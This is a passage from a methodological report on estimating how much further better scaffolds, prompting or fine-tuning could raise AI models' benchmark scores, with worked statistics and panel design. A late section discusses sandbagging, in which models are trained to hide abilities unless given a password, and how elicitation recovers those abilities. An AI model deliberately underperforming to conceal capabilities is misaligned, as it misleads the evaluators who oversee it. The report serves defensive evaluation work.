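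Several of the large gains also came from scaffolds that help the model check its work. Naptime tests each proposed solution automatically, and Huang and Yang's scaffold has the model look for errors in its own proofs. ARC Prize notes that such refinement needs a checker or an environment that returns feedback, and that existing scaffolds suit only particular kinds of task. These cases are therefore a poor guide to tasks where the agent cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

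### A vendor's claim about GPT-5

OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025. Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, claimed that the model was much better at hacking than OpenAI's assessment had indicated. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) says that GPT-5 performed as expected in isolation but doubled the performance of XBOW's agent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it does not belong in the table because it does not include two scores for the same model on the same test.

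XBOW's chart compares different models inside the same agent, on the company's internal benchmark. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, gives approximate values from it: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just under 60% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 85% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore scored higher in XBOW's agent than earlier models, but to show how much the agent added to GPT-5's score, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark with a simpler scaffold.

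Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI, found the model smarter than earlier ones but still not a dependable tool for attackers. This finding and XBOW's could both be correct, because XBOW built its agent for one kind of work and measured it on tasks of that kind, where it could succeed often and still have clear limits elsewhere. Glazunov and Brand similarly believed that models still needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers in their daily work, despite the perfect score on buffer overflow in their own tests.

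### Attempts that gained little

A better scaffold does not help every model. With 20 tries on buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 under Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models cannot reliably combine so many tools in one run. But a low score may still improve with a small change to the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score under Naptime rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating the goal.

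A second attempt does not always improve on the first. Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate method that explores several lines of attack in parallel, hoping to solve the challenges that had defeated their best agent, but it did no better. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, it got a lower score than OpenAI had reported. If OpenAI's score was valid, the lower one does not reduce the model's ceiling.

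*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the fairest evidence on how often a new scaffold helps, because Starace registered the comparisons in advance and committed to reporting all of them, including the failures. Starace planned to test three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. One scaffold was a standard loop of reasoning and action, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan before executing it.

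On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 4 points for GPT-5.5, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the harder tasks, the gaps ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku. A software fault spoiled some runs, and excluding them raised Opus's gap on the harder tasks from 14 points to 28. Noise inflates all these figures somewhat, since the best score minus the worst cannot be negative.

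Scaffolds can differ in score even when the first one tried was the best. On the easier tasks, Opus did best with the standard loop, so an evaluator who started there would have gained nothing from the other two scaffolds. On the harder tasks, another scaffold was clearly better than the standard loop for Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. That makes at least three clear improvements in ten combinations of model and difficulty (own count). The new scaffolds had a different set of tools, which may explain part of their advantage.

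Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder tasks, Opus gained the most of the Anthropic models tested, although it was the most capable of them. GPT-5.5's small gaps fit the prediction better. Five models are too few to establish whether headroom shrinks as models improve, but the results give assessors no reason to assume that it does.

### Why published cases overstate the usual gain

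Researchers who try to beat a published score and fail have little to write about, so the known cases are mostly successes. The average gain in those cases is therefore higher than a typical second team would achieve.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be (own calculation). Suppose that teams' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the figure for the nine Terminal-Bench scaffolds. A second team would outscore the first team half of the time and would raise the best score by an average of 3.7 points, counting failures as zero. Suppose also that teams publish only when they beat the first score by more than 10 points. About 14% of them would publish, and their average gain would be 15 points. A reader who saw only those papers would overestimate the usual gain by a factor of four, even if every published result were correct.

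Outside teams also choose their targets. Glazunov and Brand started from low published scores that they expected to improve on, as did Turtayev and colleagues. A score that is low because of bad luck or a crude method is easy to beat, so the gain depends as much on the first team's luck and method as on the model. Evaluators also put more work into some models than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. An outsider could probably improve more on the scores of the models that got less tuning.

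Unequal budgets add to the overstatement if the assessor wants to measure the effect of better methods. At Gemini 3 Pro's price without Poetiq's scaffold, $31 would buy about 38 runs per task, and nobody can tell from the published figures what those runs would have achieved. An assessor can correct for this by giving the first method the larger budget too, as Glazunov and Brand did when they ran Meta's prompt 20 times. An assessor who only wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do can skip this step, because such an attacker could also spend the extra money.

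Some biases run in the opposite direction. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their best scaffolds private, and attackers have a stronger reason to do so. Interest in a model also fades when its successor appears, so teams often stop before they reach its limit. Each model's later score in the table is a lower bound on its ceiling. Although the gains in the table overestimate what the next team will add, they may underestimate how much capability remains.

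Outside researchers could have less room to improve on reported scores if developers adopt the same methods. ARC Prize expects general refinement techniques to become part of commercial models. The first published score would then include gains that outsiders had to supply in 2025, so the 2025 gains would overstate the headroom of later models.

### An audit that measures a different gap

*Frontier Lag*, the 2026 audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, draws on much more data, covering 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, 4,766 of them in full text. The "publication elicitation gap" it reports is how far the tested model was behind the best model available when the researchers ran the test. Despite the name, it is not the difference between what a model scored and what it could have scored, so it doesn't provide a better average.

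The audit measured gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. A paper that tested GPT-4 in 2025 would have a large gap even if its authors had elicited everything GPT-4 could do, while one that tested the newest model with a poor prompt would have none. The audit's median therefore cannot be used to estimate headroom or added to a model's score.

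The size of the gap is also uncertain, because most papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. For the 746 papers with a usable date, the median was 3.52. The gap was positive under every assumption and grew by about four points a year.

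The audit's findings on disclosure matter more for estimating headroom. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 18.4% of all full-text papers stated an evaluation date. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a later, higher score came from better elicitation, a different setting or an updated model, which makes it hard to add reliable rows to the table.

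### Testing an estimator on past leaderboards

An assessor can test a method of estimating headroom on older models whose later scores are known. The assessor takes a model's first few entries on a public leaderboard, uses the method to forecast the best score among the later entries, and compares the forecast with the actual best score.

Suppose the first four teams' scaffolds for a model scored 40, 44, 47 and 49, and five more teams submitted entries later (invented figures). If all nine teams are exchangeable, the chance that a later one set a new best is 5/9, or 56%. The predicted best score among the nine is 50.5 under a uniform distribution and 50.8 under a normal one. The estimated upper endpoint of the uniform distribution is 52, with a 95% upper limit of 64.4 (own calculation). A later best of 58 would be below that limit but more than seven points above both predictions.

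The comparison should include the simplest forecast, which is that nobody will score above 49. In this example, that forecast misses by nine points, so the statistical forecasts did only slightly better. An estimator is not worth using if it isn't more accurate than this simple forecast across many models.

One model is not enough for a verdict, because a 56% chance is consistent with either outcome. With 20 models, each with five early and five later entries, the exchangeable rule predicts ten new bests. Fifteen or more would occur by chance only 2% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that later teams are better than earlier ones. A sound 95% upper limit would be expected to fail for one model in 20, and would fail for four or more only 1.6% of the time (own calculation). These figures assume that the models are independent. If one team entered the same new scaffold for ten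 models, all ten forecasts could fail together, and that would be closer to one failure than to ten.

The assessor must choose the models by a rule set in advance, such as every model with at least ten entries, and include those that nobody improved on. Choosing the famous cases would reintroduce the publication bias. The forecasts can use only information available at the cut-off date, so the assessor cannot drop an early entry because of a defect discovered a year later. The assessor must also run the usual checks for invalid wins on the later scores, especially since published solutions become easier to find as a test ages.

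If the forecasts are too low by a similar amount for most models, the assessor can add that amount to the next forecast. This correction would account for some of what the formulas leave out, including new tools and teams learning from each other. It would apply only to leaderboards with similar rules and a similar flow of entries. The corrected forecast would estimate what later teams are likely to achieve, not the model's ceiling, because past leaderboards contain only the methods that people tried.

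Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified is a natural candidate for testing an estimator, since its scores across nine scaffolds span 29.8 points. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which this model scored 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Those two scores confirm that the room for improvement was large, but testing an estimator also requires the scores in between and the date of each score. Anthropic released two versions of the model under the same name in 2024, so the assessor would have to establish which version each team used before attributing a higher score to better elicitation.

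## Choosing teams so that their spread is informative

Entrants to a public leaderboard choose their own methods. The nine Opus 4.6 scaffolds may score differently because their builders used different methods or because some builders were better than others, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. An assessor who recruits the teams and assigns their methods can measure the two effects separately, and then judge whether an untried method is worth paying for.

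### Setting up the panel

The assessor first lists the families of methods that could plausibly raise the score. Most of the gains described so far came from five families: prompting, tools, planning, repeated attempts with selection of the best, and fine-tuning. The assessor can also use failed runs to extend the list. For example, if agents keep giving up on programs they cannot inspect, the assessor should add a debugger. Every agent needs some prompt and some tools, so all teams should start from the same basic scaffold and change only the part that their family covers.

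Each family of methods needs at least two teams, because with only one the assessor can't tell whether the score reflects the method or the team. Each team can name the families it is competent to work in, and the assessor can assign it to one of those at random. If teams choose for themselves, the strongest may all pick the same family, and their skill will look like an advantage of the method.

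Teams should have equal budgets, unlike the 17 and 500 development hours in Palisade's first contest. A panel should fix the developer hours, the calendar time and the spending per task. Fixing the number of runs is not enough, because some scaffolds do more per run than others. In Starace's GAIA study, the standard loop averaged 22 tool calls per run on the harder tasks, while the scaffold that planned first averaged about six. Teams should develop on practice tasks and leave the scored tasks to the assessor, so that nobody can tune a prompt to the scored tasks.

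In the first round, teams work without contact. Most probability models of diverse development describe strictly isolated teams (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*). The formulas for exchangeable or independent teams therefore suit only first-round scores. This round measures how much results vary between methods and between teams using the same method.

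In the second round, all but one or two teams receive everyone's code, logs and first-round results, and each team builds the best agent it can. The best score may rise both because teams combine known methods and because they have more time. The one or two teams without access to the others' work should get the same amount of time, so that the gain from time alone can be estimated. Second-round scores should not be used to estimate headroom, because copying narrows their spread.

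### An invented panel of nine teams

Suppose an assessor recruits nine teams and assigns three to each of three families. The table gives two possible sets of first-round scores, in percent (invented figures):

| Family | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 50, 52, 54 | 50, 60, 70 |
| Tools | 58, 60, 62 | 52, 62, 66 |
| Fine-tuning | 66, 68, 70 | 54, 58, 68 |

Both panels contain the same nine scores, so they have the same best score (70), mean (60) and standard deviation (7.1). Any method that uses only the list of scores would estimate the same headroom for both.

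To use the families, write a team's score as the overall mean plus a part that belongs to its family and a part that belongs to the team. With three teams per family, the variance between families is estimated by

variance of the family means − (variance within families)/3

The subtraction is necessary because family means would differ a little by chance even if the methods were equally good. In panel A the family means are 52, 60 and 68, with a variance of 64, and the variance within families is 4. The estimated variance between families is 62.7, which gives a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with 2 within families. In panel B all three means are 60, so the formula gives a negative number, which the assessor should treat as zero. The standard deviation within families is 8.2 points (own calculation).

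In panel A, the choice of method accounts for nearly all of the spread. If three methods differ this much, a fourth could plausibly be well above or below all of them. In panel B, the spread comes from the teams, whatever method they used, and gives no reason to expect more from a new method than from another team. Forecasts for a tenth team differ accordingly (own calculation):

| Tenth team | Chance of beating 70 | Expected gain (points) |
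|---|---|---|
| Panel A, another fine-tuning team | 21% | 0.4 |
| Panel A, a team from a new family | 20% | 2.2 |
| Panel B, any family | 11% | 0.6 |

These figures assume normal distributions, count impossible scores above 100 as 100, and allow for the uncertainty in the estimated means and variances. They also treat the three families as a random sample of possible methods, so an assessor who tried the most promising methods first should expect less from the fourth family than these figures suggest.

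Panel A has only three families, so the standard deviation of its family means is poorly estimated at 8 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 50. Most of the 2.2-point gain comes from that uncertainty. If the fitted figures were exact, the two gains for panel A would be 0.2 and 0.4 points. With five families of two teams and the same standard deviation, the interval would be 5 to 23 (own calculation). So it is usually better for a panel of ten teams to have two teams from each of five families than more teams from each of two or three. Panel B's estimates are also imprecise, with a standard error of 4.8 points for each family mean, so real differences of several points between methods could go unnoticed.

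Random assignment provides a check that does not assume the scores are normally distributed. Nine scores can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, and only one of them puts the lowest three, middle three and highest three together. If the methods made no difference, panel A's result would have a probability of 1 in 280.

Now suppose panel A's teams share their work and score between 74 and 79 in the second round, while a team with the same extra time but no access to the others' work reaches 72. The best score has risen by nine points, about seven of which came from combining methods. The range has shrunk from 20 points to five because the teams pooled what they knew.

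### The theory of forced diversity

In software engineering, forced diversity means requiring separate teams to use different methods. The theory grew out of N-version programming, where separately written versions of a program can fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews two models of these joint failures.

The first is by Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Applied to elicitation, it gives each task x a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen team fails it. Two teams that work separately both fail the task with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all tasks, the chance of a joint failure is

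(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two teams would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, so two teams drawn from the same pool fail together more often than that unless every task is equally difficult. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, compared with 0.0034% if failures were independent.

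Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each method to have its own difficulties. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, the chance of a joint failure is

(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if tasks that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other. The two teams then fail the same task less often than they would if their failures were independent.

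An invented test of 100 tasks shows the size of the effect. The first team's method fails 10% of the time on each of the first 50 tasks and 70% of the time on each of the rest. The second team uses one of four methods (own calculation):

| Second team's method | Failure rate, first 50 tasks | Failure rate, other 50 | Tasks it fails | Tasks both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same method | 10% | 70% | 40 | 25 |
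| One with even difficulty | 40% | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| One with opposite strengths | 70% | 10% | 40 | 7 |
| A weak one with opposite strengths | 100% | 60% | 80 | 26 |

The first three options are equally good alone, but the pair's union score ranges from 75 to 93. Littlewood and Miller also proved that if there are fewer methods than teams and the methods are equally good on average, the best plan spreads the teams as evenly as possible among the methods. With five teams and three methods, two teams should use the first method, two the second and one the third. The proof covers systems that succeed if any one member does, which is how a union score works. Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can make a majority vote worse.

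There is little evidence on how often methods have opposite strengths. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) reanalysed Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 missile-launch programs in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*. They paired each program from one university with each from the other. In 90 of the 162 pairs both programs had failures, and in 54 of those 90 the two never failed on the same test, though most of the programs failed so rarely that many pairs could have avoided overlap by luck. Averaged over all pairs, however, joint failures were 30 times as common as independence would predict, because some pairs shared many. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project, so an assessor should check for negative correlation in the first-round results for each task. Tasks that no method can solve will push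 every pair towards positive correlation.

### What assigned methods cost

The last row of the invented test shows the main drawback of choosing teams with different methods. The weak method's strengths are opposite to the first method's, and the two teams' failures are negatively correlated: they jointly fail 26 tasks, where independence would predict 32. But two teams using the first method would jointly fail only 25, so the assessor would have done slightly better by using that method for both teams.

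Popov and colleagues worked out when such a requirement pays off. Their result also holds for the best score of two teams that work independently. Let q_A be the chance that a team using the better method misses some target score, q_B the same chance for the worse method, and α the probability that a team left to itself would choose the better one. Requiring one team of each gives a chance q_A × q_B that both miss. Free choice is better only if α exceeds

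1 / (1 + √(q_A/q_B))

Suppose there are two teams and two methods, and the better method misses the target 20% of the time and the worse one 80%. If each team is assigned a different method, both teams miss 16% of the time, assuming their misses are independent. If each team chooses a method at random, both miss 25% of the time, and if both always choose the better method, both miss 4% of the time (own calculation). Letting teams choose independently is therefore better than assigning methods only if each team picks the better method more than two thirds of the time. Assigning methods protects an assessor who does not know which method is better, but wastes effort if the teams already know.

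The formula leaves out a second drawback of assigning methods, which is that a team may be worse at an assigned method than at its own specialty. Letting teams name the families they can work in reduces this problem. The assessor can also pay some teams for an additional entry that uses any method they like. The best score is taken from all valid entries, whoever chose their methods, so a weak assigned entry costs money but does not lower that score.

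### Why one scaffold is not enough

Starace's preregistered study of GAIA shows how the best scaffold depends on the model. The following table gives the share of correct runs on the harder tasks, leaving out runs spoiled by a software fault (own calculation from the published counts):

| Model | Standard loop (%) | Planner, actor and rater (%) | Plan, then execute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
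| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater worked best for the three Claude models, while the scaffold that planned first worked best for the other two models. An assessor who chose a scaffold by testing Gemini and then used it on Haiku would have measured less than half of the score Haiku reached with its best scaffold. The two scaffolds had identical tools, so the difference in ranking must come from how they organised the work. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and the pattern may differ with it on.

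Opus's gap of 28 points falls to 14 if runs that did not finish count as failures. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All 15 incomplete combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty involved Claude models, mainly because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the test software could not read. Opus lost 43 of its 258 harder runs this way under the best scaffold and none under the standard loop. If all 43 had succeeded, the gap would be 31 points (own calculation). The 28-point figure is right only if they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished. That may be too generous, since the error occurred when agents fetched web pages, and tasks that need more pages may also be harder.

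In Liu and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified, six of nine gaps between scaffolds changed significantly with the model. For example, epam-ai-run led SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The order of the scaffolds reversed in two comparisons. In one of these, the gap between Agentless and epam-ai-run changed by about 75 tasks, or 15 percentage points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

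These were public submissions, so the teams had chosen which models to use and how hard to work on each. A scaffold may have done well with one model because its builders spent months tuning the two together. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat the differences as effects of the scaffold. Starace's study avoids that problem, and together the two studies make it likely that the best method really varies by model.

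*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of agents' scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. A panel that tests one model measures how much that model's score depends on the scaffold. If the interaction is large, the assessor cannot reuse the panel's ranking of methods for the next model and has to run at least part of the panel again.

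### Recruiting the teams

Getting nine competent teams to take part may be harder than designing the panel. Petrov and Volkov report who responded when Palisade recruited for its first hacking contest, which had a prize pool of $7,500:

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups in offensive AI security | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI laboratories | 2 | 1 | 0 |
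| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Palisade had expected the startups to welcome the publicity, but most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies either serve particular customers or already prove themselves in bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find security flaws. Two of 14 invitations succeeded, and at that rate an assessor would need to invite about 63 teams to get nine (own calculation), though a paid contract should attract more teams than the chance of a prize would.

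The four uninvited entrants included CAI's team, which tied for the highest score. Only two of the three individuals' entries appear in the final standings. Volunteers can raise the best score, but they bring their own methods, so an assessor cannot rely on them to cover every family of methods on the list. They may also leave early. Palisade invited all the contestants to the second contest a week later, and of the five outside teams only CAI's took part. An assessor who plans a sharing round should therefore hold back part of each team's payment until that round is over.

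An assessor can also buy the scaffolds themselves. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, describes an offer by the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) to buy or license scaffolds that improved planning, execution and coding. Applicants had to submit a proposal by 30 November 2024, and those who passed that stage had until 15 March 2025 to deliver. The institute set payments at its discretion, based mainly on development time and success. It also ran a bounty for new tests and gave builders who reached the second stage £2,000 for computing costs.

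The scaffolds had to run in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. A common format lets an assessor run every scaffold on the same model with the same budget, including on confidential tests that outside teams may not see. The assessor can also use the proposal stage to build a varied panel, by accepting proposals that cover missing families and rejecting another variation on a planning loop that several teams already use. But teams that never see the final tests cannot adapt their scaffolds to them, so purchased scaffolds may score lower than they would have if their builders had had access.

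### Testing the panel on a known ability

An assessor never knows the full capability of the model under test, but can check the teams on another model whose hidden ability is known. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) uses models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and can be compared with the score that elicitation methods reach without the password.

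The researchers used two kinds of model. A password-locked model has learned to give wrong answers when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that a circuit-broken model gets further training, which also changes its internal representations when the password is missing. This makes its ability to answer correctly harder to recover.

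On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. *The Elicitation Game* also suggests that combining techniques helps, and recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. A panel made up only of prompting teams could therefore pass a multiple-choice check and still miss most of a coding ability.

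Other experiments also show that fine-tuning is effective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* reports that writing the opening words of the model's answer recovers part of a hidden ability without any training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) finds that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations is often enough to recover a hidden ability fully, even if the demonstrations cover only a narrow subject area. If there are no demonstrations but someone can judge the answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often works too, though less reliably. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), prompting was unreliable, while training on one correct demonstration restored full performance but sometimes also improved models that had nothing hidden.

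To calibrate a panel, the assessor gives every team a password-locked model alongside the real one, without saying which is which. In a hypothetical example, if the locked model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a team that reaches 60% has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. The assessor should compare this recovery rate across families, since the scores from a family that recovers little are poor evidence about the real model's limit.

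A team that recovers 80% of a locked model's hidden ability may not get 80% of the way to the real model's ceiling. Researchers hid the locked ability with one specific kind of training, which a short course of further training may easily undo. The real model often has headroom because it lacks a tool or its context is badly managed, and tests on a locked model don't cover these problems. Failure on the locked model is therefore a good reason to distrust a panel, but success is only mildly reassuring.

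### When to stop adding teams

There is no published rule for when an assessor has tried enough teams, but the calculations above suggest one. The assessor can stop as soon as the best valid score settles the decision. For instance, if a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 65%, a valid score of 70% from one team is enough to require them.

If the decision is still open, the assessor should compare how likely each kind of team is to change it for the money spent. Suppose the safeguards apply once a score reaches 80%, and panel A's best score is 70%. Another fine-tuning team has about a 0.1% chance of reaching 80%, while a team from a new family has about an 8% chance. For panel B, the chance is 1.4% for any team (own calculation). In panel A, a team from a new family is better value even if it costs many times as much. In panel B, it is worth trying only if it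 costs about the same or the assessor has another reason to expect a difference.

For the nine Opus 4.6 scaffolds, the expected gain from a similar tenth team was under half a point. The nine had no assigned families, so nobody can estimate the gain from a different kind of team the same way. Popov and colleagues' result supports spending the next part of the budget on a new family in such cases, since diversity limits the damage when nobody knows which method is best.

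The rule for the chance of a new best also works for families. If an untried family is as promising as the others and has the same number of teams, it has a 25% chance of producing the best score after three families and a 17% chance after all five on the list above. Reducing the chance to 5% takes 19 families, which few assessors could afford. These figures are too high if the assessor tried the most promising families first, and too low if somebody invents a much better method.

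The rule is to stop adding teams to a family once another similar team is unlikely to affect the decision, and to keep enough money to try at least one new family until every family on the list has been tried. After that, the assessor stops when the budget runs out or when no remaining idea justifies its cost. Stopping for either reason does not show that the model has reached its ceiling.

### What to report

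Zhang and colleagues argue that agents' scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is disclosed, including how it builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. A panel's report needs those details for every scaffold, along with the following:

- the exact model version, reasoning setting, test version and time limits
- the families considered, and the reason for leaving out any that nobody tried
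- how many teams the assessor invited, how many accepted, and how each one got its method
- developer hours, spending per task and number of attempts for each team
- every team's score and results for each task, including teams that did badly or withdrew
- the number of missing or invalid runs, with the scores calculated both with those runs left out and with them counted as failures
- the variance between and within families in the first round, with intervals
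- second-round scores, kept separate, and the score of any team that had extra time without shared work
- how much hidden ability each family recovered from the locked model
- why the assessor stopped, and which untried method looked most promising at that point
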